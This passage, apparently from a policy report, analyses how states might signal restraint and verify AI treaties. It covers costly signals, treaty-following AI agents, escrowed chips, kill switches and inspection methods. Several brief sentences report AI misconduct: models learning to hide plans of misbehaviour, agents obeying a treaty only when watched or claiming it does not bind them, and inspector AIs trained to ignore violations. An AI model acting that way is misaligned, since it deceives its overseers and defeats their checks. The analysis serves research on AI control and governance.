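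Each government would also have AI of its own. If both sides in a debate over a treaty used equally good systems, much of their effect might cancel out. But the two sides may not have equal access, and a country without advanced AI might have to rely on foreign companies to defend against AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI developers could gain influence even if everyone had access, by deciding which positions their models argue for.

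These objections make it unlikely that today's AI could talk a well-advised government out of an important treaty. They are weaker when AI is used to sway public opinion, and they would matter less if AI became superpersuasive.

### Defences and honest uses

AI could also help leaders resist manipulation. A government could have an AI adviser check each claim in a conversation as it is made and point out what the other side has left out. Part of this already seems feasible, because in the 2025 study an AI model's accuracy ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might be less subject to the emotions and mental limits that distort human decisions, and so reduce the risk of war through miscalculation. They also warn that AI could spread deception, including deception by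 third parties, on a scale that makes miscalculation more likely.

But an adviser is useful only if its owner can trust it. A corrupted adviser might flag every honest offer as a trick. Governments could reduce this risk by using several systems from different developers and having people investigate when the systems disagree, although systems trained on similar data might make the same mistakes.

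Checking facts is easier than checking intentions. An adviser can compare a claim about missile numbers with satellite images, but no image shows whether a leader means to keep a promise. A reliable lie detector would help, but existing ones are poor. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow.

Even a much better detector would make many mistakes. Suppose it judged 90% of statements correctly, and one promise in ten was a lie. Out of 100 promises, it would catch nine of the ten lies but also flag nine honest promises, so half of its accusations would be false. The two states would also have to agree on whose detector to use, and each could reasonably suspect that a detector built by its rival would clear the rival's leaders.

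Lie detection could resolve simple mistrust, because two states that both wanted restraint could prove it. It would help much less with a commitment problem, which can exist even when both leaders are honest.

Better lie detection would also make threats more believable, which isn't always safe. In one of Payne's simulated nuclear crises, Claude, which had a strong record of following through on its signals, played both sides. Each side believed the other's threats, but neither backed down, and nuclear weapons were used on the fourth turn.

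Governments could also use AI to argue for sound agreements. Many arms control proposals are technical and easy to misrepresent, and an AI that patiently answered each voter's or senator's questions might win support that a speech could not. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed if its claims were accurate. But support won in one conversation would probably fade, so people would have to keep making the case for a treaty that needed public backing for decades. A rival that knew AI had created this support might also doubt how long it would last.

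## Can a state prove it would not abuse overwhelming power?

A state probably can't prove this to a rival that expects the worst. If the rival is unsure, the state may still be able to convince it that the danger is too small to justify a preventive war.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest propose a way for the United States to try to show that it would not abuse overwhelming power. It would promise never to use AI to threaten another state's survival, but it could still keep its lead, grow richer and defend itself. They argue that this would serve American interests, because a war with a major rival would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

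A promise that covered only the government might not be enough, because private companies build the most advanced American systems. Research that Patell and Guest cite found that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Why today's promise may not hold

Future gains may far exceed any penalty that a state accepts today. Suppose the United States agreed to forfeit $1 trillion, about 3% of its annual economic output, if it broke its word. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same sum would be about 0.3% of output, and dominance might be worth far more than it is now.

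The state's intentions could also change. A peaceful president might lose an election to an aggressive one, grow more ambitious as dominance came within reach, or fall under the influence of a very persuasive AI. Past restraint is weak evidence of future restraint, because no leader has ever held such power.

Patell and Guest study these obstacles with a game adapted from Fearon and Powell. The stronger state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The stronger state first sends a signal, such as a promise backed by a penalty. The rival then chooses whether to attack. If it doesn't, the stronger state gains its lead and chooses whether to exploit it.

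Suppose peace is worth 0 to both states. Dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive state and 0 to a restrained one. Each side would lose 40 in a preventive war, and a state would lose 200 if its rival dominated it.

If an aggressive state would gain 100 by exploiting its lead, a penalty of 60 for breaking its promise would not reassure the rival, because the state would still gain 40. With a penalty of 100 or more, even an aggressive state would gain nothing by breaking the promise, so the rival could rely on it without knowing whether the state is aggressive.

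Suppose the state instead pays 30 at the start and can never recover it. A restrained state would pay, because a war would cost it 40. An aggressive state would pay too, because it could exploit its lead later and keep 70. A larger payment doesn't help, because an aggressive state would pay up to 140 to avoid an early war, while a restrained state would stop at 40.

### Four kinds of costly signal

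Fearon distinguished signals that sink costs from signals that tie a state's hands. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek added two more types by classifying signals according to when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does later.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise avoid or recover the cost? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
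| Sunk cost | Now | No | Paying for research on AI that respects treaties |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | A binding commitment to fund that research every year |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | A public promise that voters would punish a leader for breaking |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes | A deposit that the state gets back if it behaves |

In the game, instalment costs fail for the same reason as sunk costs. The state incurs them whether or not it keeps its promise, so they give an aggressive state no reason to hold back. Tied hands and reducible costs can both work, because they leave the state worse off if it breaks its promise.

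People may not follow this logic when they judge a signal. Quek asked 1,707 Americans to rate, from 0 to 6, how likely a country was to carry out a threat of war. A high sunk cost raised the average rating from 3.4 to 4.3, and a high reducible cost raised it from 3.1 to 5.0. Low costs made a difference only when they were reducible. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* that sinking costs and tying hands both affected how members of Israel's parliament judged a country's resolve.

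These experiments tested signals of resolve, but a promise of restraint has to reassure a rival that the state making it will not use its power. If governments judge such promises the same way, an expensive gesture could help a sincere state avoid a war, but it could also help an aggressive state deceive its rival.

### When a signal reveals intentions

A penalty of 100 reassures the rival by changing what an aggressive state would do. It doesn't reveal whether the state that made the promise is aggressive, because either kind of state would accept the penalty to avoid a war. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon distinguished them.

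A penalty for breaking the promise can separate aggressive states from restrained ones if an aggressive state is afraid to leave its lead unused. Suppose it worries that a rival it spares will build equally powerful AI, and counts that risk as a loss of 50. If the penalty is 150, an aggressive state that makes the promise ends up with −50 whether it keeps its word or breaks it. A war now would leave it with −40, so it refuses to make the promise. A restrained state doesn't have this fear, so it makes the promise.

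This works only if the penalty is at least 140, which is the value of dominance plus the cost of war, and an aggressive state sees an unused lead as at least as bad as a war. The signal then prevents a war with a restrained state, but not with an aggressive one. If the fear of leaving the lead unused is worth only 30, an aggressive state makes and keeps the promise, but only if the penalty is at least 130.

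For simplicity, the model assumes that the rival is certain the stronger state will gain its lead, and that both know the costs and gains. There are only two kinds of state, and neither changes. The model also assumes that a breach is always punished. If the state had a 50% chance of escaping punishment, the penalty would have to be 200 instead of 100.

### Would anyone punish a breach?

Public promises rely on audience costs, but the evidence that leaders face them is mixed. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment from which Takei concluded that the prospect of damage to a state's reputation abroad can make its reassurances credible. But Quek notes that the historian Marc Trachtenberg looked at a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

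Overwhelming power would make punishment from abroad even less likely. A state that mistreats others today can lose trade, allies and future agreements. Suppose these losses would normally total 60 units for the United States. If AI let it produce almost everything it needed and defend itself alone, the total might fall to 10.

Dominance might not be very tempting, though. A state with far better AI could become enormously rich in peace and keep a good reputation. If conquering its rivals would add only 10 to its payoff, even a small audience cost would be enough to deter it. This argument is weaker for a leader who wants dominance for security or enjoys power over others.

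### Giving Congress more control

The United States could raise the domestic penalty for a breach by making it harder for a president to attack alone. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without its approval. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to report such action within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorises them. The Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities". The Trump administration held that it did not need Congress's approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

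Patell and Guest suggest a law that would require the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. A 2014 bill, which never became law, covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A law with the same wording could miss an AI-enabled first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, because such a strike might use only machines and end within hours.

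A president could also act covertly. The law normally requires notice to the congressional intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances a president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders. Sometimes the president can report afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress and the White House have interpreted differently. Congress could replace the phrase with a fixed deadline.

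New weapons built with AI might be hidden in Special Access Programs, which protect the Defense Department's most sensitive secrets. Some of these programs have a "waived" status, which limits reports to a handful of people in Congress. Patell and Guest suggest banning this status for AI-derived weapons. A foreign government still wouldn't see the weapons, but it would know that more Americans could object. But new rules for such weapons might convince rivals that the United States was close to having them.

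These measures also make a change of intentions less dangerous. If the president and Congress each had an independent 20% chance of turning aggressive, the chance that both would is only 4%. In reality the two chances are not fully independent, because the same election or crisis could change both institutions. A president might also ignore the law, and a rival that had seen earlier presidents work around Congress would take this into account.

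Besides these institutional limits, the United States could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint or adopt a formal policy against first strikes. A later president could easily reverse either.

### AI that refuses to attack other states

Governments need people to carry out an attack, and some of those people might refuse or leak the plan. An AI that obeyed every order would remove this check. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that follow a government's orders unless doing so would break a particular treaty.

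Before acting, such an agent would look for treaty clauses that might apply, consider how to interpret them, and estimate the risk of a breach. It would refuse if the risk was too high. Patell and Guest suggest a similar approach, in which developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how an AI system should behave. If every powerful American system reliably refused to help with a breach, no penalty would be needed to deter the United States, because it could not carry one out with AI.

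A government could try to get around the refusals by retraining the system, since anyone with a model's weights can remove refusals cheaply. It could give the forbidden work to another department's agents if the treaty didn't cover them. It could also ask for help with ordinary scientific research and use the results to build weapons. A rule broad enough to prevent this would also block much useful research.

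An AI agent might find a treaty loophole for its government. Maas and Olasunkanmi imagine an agent concluding that a treaty does not bind it, because treaties bind states and it is neither a state nor legally acting for one. The treaty could close this loophole by naming the AI agents it covers.

A company that supplies AI to its own government may also resist pressure from that government. The Guardian reported that Anthropic insisted it could not remove safeguards during a dispute over the US military's AI capabilities. But a rival state can't count on every developer to resist.

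Making an AI system follow its legal conclusions is probably a bigger obstacle than giving it legal skill. In a 2025 international moot court competition, anonymous AI-written submissions received average to superior scores, although judges found their substantive analysis weak. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in getting an AI to act on its conclusions, because the proposal assumes that an AI can reflect on whether an action is legal and then refuse if it is not.

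Reading an agent's written reasoning may not reveal whether it will follow the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe experiments in which models penalised during training for openly planning to misbehave learned to hide those plans. An agent could also follow the treaty only when it thought someone was watching. Maas and Olasunkanmi considered the agents of 2025 too brittle and unreliable for their scheme.

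The refusals would also have to persist when AI systems helped build their successors, so each generation would have to refuse to create a new one without the same rule. Nobody knows how to guarantee this, and Patell and Guest warn that finding a way could be dangerous. Developers need to be able to change an AI's goals if they discover a serious mistake, and a method that locked in respect for sovereignty could also lock in something much worse.

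Even if AI systems always refused to help abuse power, a rival would have to confirm that the United States had not altered them or built others in secret. That would require inspecting AI models, chips and data centres.

### Assets held abroad

The United States could instead place something valuable in escrow with a third party, who would return it only if the United States kept its promise. In the game, a deposit works like a penalty, so it must be worth at least 100. The deposit's advantage over a good reputation is that an outsider already holds it when the United States becomes dominant.

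Deciding when to return the deposit is difficult. If the United States got it back after five years, it could wait five years and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips abroad indefinitely while American companies use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word.

A dominant United States might try to take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it detected an attack on the rival, so the United States would have to strike both countries at once. The United States could also cheat more quietly, by building so many newer chips at home that it no longer cared about the old ones.

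The deposit could grow with the American economy to prevent this. Patell and Guest also mention assets that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, but few governments would give up dominance to recover them.

The host would also have a commitment problem, because it might seize the chips even if the United States had done nothing wrong. The arrangement would need hardware that the host could disable but not use, and that protected American models from theft. It would also need a way to confirm a breach quickly.

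### Weapons that can only defend

Most weapons useful for defence can also support an attack. In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. Such a weapon might stay locked until its own sensors and software indicated that an enemy had attacked.

A simpler version would limit where a weapon can operate. An interceptor drone, for example, could shut down when it left its own country's airspace. A machine can work out where it is much more easily than who started a war. Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, but these restrain individuals rather than the government that holds the codes.

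The owner of an active shield could cheat by feeding it false evidence of an attack, removing the lock, or building identical weapons without one. Locks would not reassure the rival if the owner's unlocked weapons were enough to defeat it. The rival could also cheat by jamming the sensors so that the weapons stayed locked during a real attack. In negotiations over what should open the locks, each state would have a reason to favour conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

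Current AI is poorly suited to this judgement. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on military AI, warns that a targeting system trained in one environment can be confidently wrong in another, and that neither operators nor today's systems can reliably spot the mistake in time. A shield would need software that neither side could fool, locks that its owner could not remove, and a way for the owner to show that it had no large stock of ordinary weapons.

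Some defensive weapons would frighten a rival even if they worked as promised. An interceptor that fires only at incoming missiles could still help its owner strike first, by stopping the few missiles the rival had left to retaliate with. To prevent this, a lock on the interceptor would have to distinguish an unprovoked attack from retaliation.

### Automatic penalties

A machine could also punish a breach without waiting for voters, Congress or foreign governments to act. If it detected an American first strike, it might cut the power to important military data centres or lock weapons and financial systems. The United States would know in advance that it could not persuade anyone to waive the penalty.

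The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included something similar. If one of the parties complained of serious violations, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions had returned. A kill switch would carry out the penalty itself, so it would not depend on governments in this way.

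The United States could try to escape the penalty by blocking the sensors, disabling the switch before an attack, or building replacement systems outside its reach. The expense of replacements would discourage some cheating. Patell and Guest consider extending the trigger to cover any attempt to build replacements, but the machine would then have to detect secret projects as well as attacks.

If the machine had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, it would have about a 10% chance of wrongly disabling American systems within a decade. A rival could also fake evidence of an American attack and strike while those systems were down.

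A temporary lock would limit the damage from a mistake, but it would also be a weaker deterrent. If people could override the machine, a dominant government could use the override to escape punishment. An automatic penalty would therefore need sensors and software that both states trusted to recognise a first strike, and no such system exists.

Patell and Guest present escrow, active shields and automatic penalties as speculative. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and are not sure it should.

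### Might partial reassurance be enough?

A rival can decide against a preventive war without proof. In the example, the rival loses 40 from war and 200 from domination, so it attacks only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%.

This leaves some room for intentions to change. Suppose a restrained state has a 5% chance of turning aggressive each year. The chance that it has done so is about 19% after four years and 23% after five. If the rival expects to catch up in AI within four years, the promise only has to last that long.

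Patell and Guest argue that real governments would have other doubts. They might not be sure that AI can give any state a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. Experts disagree about whether AI can give any state such an advantage. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve military deception and so make it harder to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons.

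These doubts reduce the penalty needed to prevent a war. For example, a rival might not know how much an American government would gain from dominance, and think any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If the rival is certain that the United States will become dominant, a penalty of 80 is enough, because that leaves a 20% chance that the gain exceeds the penalty. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that dominance is possible, and a 70% chance that the United States will achieve it if so, a penalty of about 53 is enough, and several modest measures might add up to that.

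The same calculation shows how partial reassurance could fail. As American AI improved, the rival might raise both estimates to 90%, which would require a penalty of about 75. The promise would need to become stronger while economic growth made any fixed penalty matter less.

The measures could also increase the rival's fear. If new rules for AI weapons convinced it that America's chance of success was 90% instead of 70%, a penalty of 53 would leave a 25% chance of domination, and the rival would attack.

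How much the rival would lose in a war matters at least as much as these doubts. If it would lose 120, it would tolerate a 60% chance of domination, so the 42% chance in the example would not lead to war even without a penalty. Two nuclear powers may be close to this position. But if the rival expected domination to mean its own destruction, and valued that at −2,000, it would tolerate only a 6% chance, and the United States would need a penalty of about 86.

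Partial reassurance is much less likely to stop sabotage than war. Suppose the rival would lose only 2 by launching a cyberattack that halved the danger of domination. The attack would then be worthwhile whenever that danger was above 2%. Measures that reduced the danger from 42% to 19% would prevent a war in the original example, but the rival would still have good reason to attack American data centres with malware.

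## Can an agreement to hold back be checked and enforced?

Unlike a one-sided promise, an agreement lets each state hold back only as long as the other does. It can work between governments that don't trust each other if neither would gain by cheating. For this, other states must be likely to detect a violation in time to prevent breakout, and their response must harm the violator. Breakout is when a state leaves the agreement, openly or in secret, and gains the forbidden capability before anyone can respond.

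Governments could begin some checks on AI soon, but reliable checks on what happens inside a rival's data centres would probably take a few years to develop. More efficient training is also making limits on computing power harder to enforce.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose a state gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if others catch it. If they have a probability *p* of catching it, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. The state has no reason to cheat if *p* is at least *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If *L* is 50, the others need about a 67% chance of catching it when *G* is 100, and about a 95% chance when *G* is 1,000.

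A harsher penalty can make up for weaker inspection. When *G* is 1,000, raising *L* to 500 brings the required chance of detection back down to 67%. But a state might not fear any penalty if it expected superintelligence to make it too strong to punish.

Inspectors also have to detect cheating early enough for other governments to respond. Suppose a secret project takes a year and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding it each month. Their chance of finding it before it succeeds is 72%, enough to deter the state in the first example. But if other governments need three months to respond, inspectors must find the project within nine months. That lowers their chance to 61%, which is no longer enough to deter that state. If faster AI research cut the project to six months, inspectors would have only three months to find it, and their chance would fall to 27%.

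Inspection doesn't have to be perfect, though. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes making cheating detectable and its consequences severe enough that each government finds it rational to comply. Wagman, who once ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two countries could agree on this even if the only value they share is a wish to avoid catastrophe.

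### Why states refuse inspectors

Few arms races end in agreements, which is puzzling if inspection can make both sides better off. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often refuse inspections because those that reveal enough to reassure a rival may also reveal enough to help it attack. Fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, they argue, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

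In the earlier dispute over a province worth 100, B would concede up to 70 to avoid a war that would cost each side 10. Suppose A, which has a 60% chance of winning, also insists on inspecting B's military sites. If the inspections raise A's chance of winning to 70%, a war is worth 60 to A, and a deal that gives it between 60 and 70 can still hold. If they raise A's chance to 85%, a war is worth 75 to A, which is more than B would concede, so B would do better to keep the inspectors out.

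B refuses because A can't credibly promise not to use what its inspectors learn. Coe and Vaynman show that without this commitment problem, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq faced this trade-off after the 1991 Gulf War. According to Coe and Vaynman, it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced Washington that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. American suspicion had some basis, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected, and it planned to resume its weapons work once sanctions ended.

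An AI treaty could create a similar problem. A map of a rival's data centres, including their power supplies and networks, would help inspectors look for forbidden training runs, but it would also help the inspectors' government sabotage the data centres.

### What happened to earlier treaties

States have found it easiest to limit weapons that they can count from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch being built, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted inspections so that it could make sure Germany stayed weak. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit missile launchers, which each side could photograph from space.

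When outside observation isn't enough, governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and Moscow worried about espionage. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

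The superpowers did accept inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, after they came to see the trade-off as less severe. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process, and the United States responded by withholding its own data. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that by then the countries involved had already abandoned the 1987 treaty and agreements on observation flights and conventional forces. Nothing replaced New START when it expired. Even a good inspection system that has lasted for years can therefore collapse when one side no longer wants it.

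The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so it did little to expose the secret Soviet weapons programme, part of which operated under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989, fourteen years after the convention came into force.

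Inspectors would have found biological weapons harder to check than missiles. Daley points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and that the factory around it may hold valuable trade secrets. States later tried to add an inspection system to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks failed amid disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

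Daley places AI between these two cases. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is as conspicuous as a missile silo because it needs a large building and enormous amounts of electricity. But like a fermenter, it can do both permitted and forbidden work. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic, arguing that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and have few ties to the rest of the economy. That may be true of a dedicated government project, but it is less true of private companies that could use the same chips to serve customers one week and train a new model the next.

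### How inspectors could check AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that inspectors would have to check both the AI work a state declares and whether it is hiding any more. A state that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so it could use a hidden data centre even if inspectors could see every calculation in the declared ones.

The search for hidden data centres would start with the chips. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new ones from the production line. Chips already sold would be harder to find. Governments would have to combine sales records, data on electricity use, spying, tips from insiders and short-notice inspections.

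Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. One method is to repeat part of the work. A developer would save copies of a model at intervals during training and give inspectors a short code computed from each copy, which would expose any later change to the copy without revealing its contents. The inspectors would later pick a few stretches of training at random, run them again on a secure computer and compare the results with the saved copies. Power meters would help show whether the developer had declared all the work the chips had done. If a data centre's electricity use suggested 10 units of computing and the developer had declared 7, the developer would have to explain the other 3.

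The secure computer would have to protect the developer's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that the rival states would build and guard together. The inspected state would load its model and code, and the inspecting state would load its tests. Neither would see the other's data, and only the result would leave the building.

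Chips could also enforce limits themselves, for example by blocking training runs above a certain size. Proposals for hardware-enabled guarantees would do this by putting secure processors and tamper-resistant casings on or around AI chips. But a rival would want proof that the hardware had no hidden switch or back door, and inspectors can't check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of these controls, so that no single government could shut down another's data centres.

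| Method | How soon states could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spying and satellite images | Now | Reveals little about what chips are doing |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Soon, with little preparation | Loyal staff may keep quiet or lie |
| Security features already on some leading chips | Soon for those chips | Skilled state hackers might defeat them |
| Devices that monitor data-centre networks | Perhaps months to build and install | Nobody has shown that they work at scale |
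| Power meters and repeated training | After more research | A cheater might fake the training data or code |
| New features built into chips | Several years | Rivals can't fully inspect finished chips |

Harack and colleagues' estimate that network devices would take months assumes a focused effort. Governments would need longer to trust the devices. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that the work should start early because testing takes a long time. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons.

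Several weak detection methods could together form a strong system. If each of the six in the table had a 40% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one would catch it. In practice, one way of hiding a violation could defeat several methods at once. For example, a small, loyal team at a hidden site would leave no network to monitor and might produce no whistleblower.

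### A treaty to stop superintelligence

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows how strict an agreement might have to be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the basic calculations that chips perform, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Some existing open models, such as DeepSeek-R1, took about four times the upper limit to train. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

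Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. If each chip performed 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, a hidden group of 16 would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A state could hide several such groups and link them, so inspectors would still have to look for small sites.

The draft would also ban research into better AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on computing would otherwise become useless. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would help governments track it through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. The ban may be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since a state can hide a few researchers more easily than a data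 centre.

The treaty would leave the world's chips in place, so a state could openly quit and break out quickly. With 100,000 chips running at the same rate, it could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. If states instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. But the world would also lose most of the benefits of existing AI, which would make it even harder to persuade states to join the treaty.

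### What if powerful AI needs fewer chips?

A limit on computing limits what AI can do only indirectly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four years. If algorithms improved twice as fast, the same drop would take about two years.

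Training runs are already smaller than many outsiders believed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced what AI could do. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, warned that a regulatory threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> could miss highly capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June.

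The difference changes how many chips inspectors have to look for. At 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second per chip, a three-month run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs about 13,000 chips. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> needs about 1,300, and one of 10<sup>24</sup> about 130. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they could miss the two smaller runs.

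One commenter on the forum LessWrong called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that rely on monitoring computing power (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). A reply pointed out that Kaplan's statement covered most Claude models, not all, so the most powerful ones may have used more. The disclosure is less damaging to the draft treaty than to looser proposals, because a run just under 10<sup>26</sup> would still be almost 100 times over the draft's limit. But the disclosure suggests that a treaty that sets a limit on computing power would have to start with a low one and reduce it over time. Fujimoto and Benz add that negotiations are so slow that the technology can change before they finish.

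States could instead limit what models can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model, whether the improvement came from more chips or better algorithms. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's measure of loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. States that limited only computing might not detect such a change.

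Loss is also an incomplete measure of a model's capabilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it doesn't capture the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. OpenAI measured loss on its own private code, so a foreign government couldn't repeat the test. A neutral data centre could run a shared test, but only on models that states had declared.

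Wagman proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and slow down if those signs appear. These signs track the danger more closely than chip counts do, but they are much harder to check. METR, for example, could not determine whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

### Who would punish a violator?

Inspectors usually can't punish violators. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, reports violations to the UN Security Council. The United States, China and Russia could each veto Council penalties against themselves, so any punishment of a superpower would have to come mainly from its rival.

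A threat to punish has to be credible too. The 67% needed in the first example is the chance that others will both catch the cheater and punish it. If they punish only 80% of the violations they find, they need to find 83% of all violations. If they punish only 60%, even perfect inspection isn't enough.

Governments may hesitate to respond to a violation because a response could start a crisis, or because the evidence is ambiguous. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The United States protested but stayed in the treaty. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Six years of diplomatic pressure worked because the radar never threatened to change the balance of power quickly. Such pressure would probably be far too slow against a secret AI project.

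If one state cheats, the most credible punishment is for the other to restart its own programme, since it would want to do that anyway. This would deter cheating only if the second state could catch up. A state could improve its chances of catching up by keeping its researchers and data centres ready, but that would also let it break out of the agreement faster itself.

Milder penalties could come sooner. Daley suggests that the parties agree beforehand on a series of penalties, such as tougher inspections and then a loss of access to each other's markets. Scher and colleagues also begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but would allow states to disrupt a forbidden project if those measures failed. Disrupting a nuclear power's project would carry all the dangers of sabotage.

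Smaller countries would be easier to restrain, because the United States and China together could cut off their supply of advanced chips if both were willing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two superpowers stopped and other countries did not, one of the others might catch up in a couple of years.

### Could AI make inspections cheaper or more private?

AI could search satellite images for new data centres, compare electricity use with declared work, and read far more code than human inspectors could. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that such tools don't always make arms control easier, because they can also make espionage more effective. Daley explains that even a series of routine compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records.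 A state would also have to consider what future AI might extract from data it handed over today.

A neutral data centre could offer more privacy, because an AI inspector could read a developer's code there, report only whether it broke the rules, and then be erased along with everything it had seen. Both states would have to examine the inspector first, since either might try to train it to ignore certain violations or leak secrets in its answers. Daley wants any such system to let the inspected state check exactly what information leaves the building. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in a few narrow tasks, but they have not shown that their methods would work against a determined government.

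Cheap automated checks could also produce false accusations. If software checked each of 1,000 data centres once a month, and each check had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it would wrongly report about 12 violations a year. People would have to investigate each one, probably by asking for more access, and opponents could present any unresolved case as proof that the treaty had failed.

Cheaters could also use AI to disguise a forbidden training run as permitted work, or to get around a sensor. The two governments could test their monitoring methods on each other's harmless data centres before signing anything. Scientists from many countries did similar work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, developing and testing its monitoring methods together over two decades. Daley doubts that governments will have nearly as long to do this for AI.

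## Are the United States and China in this position now?

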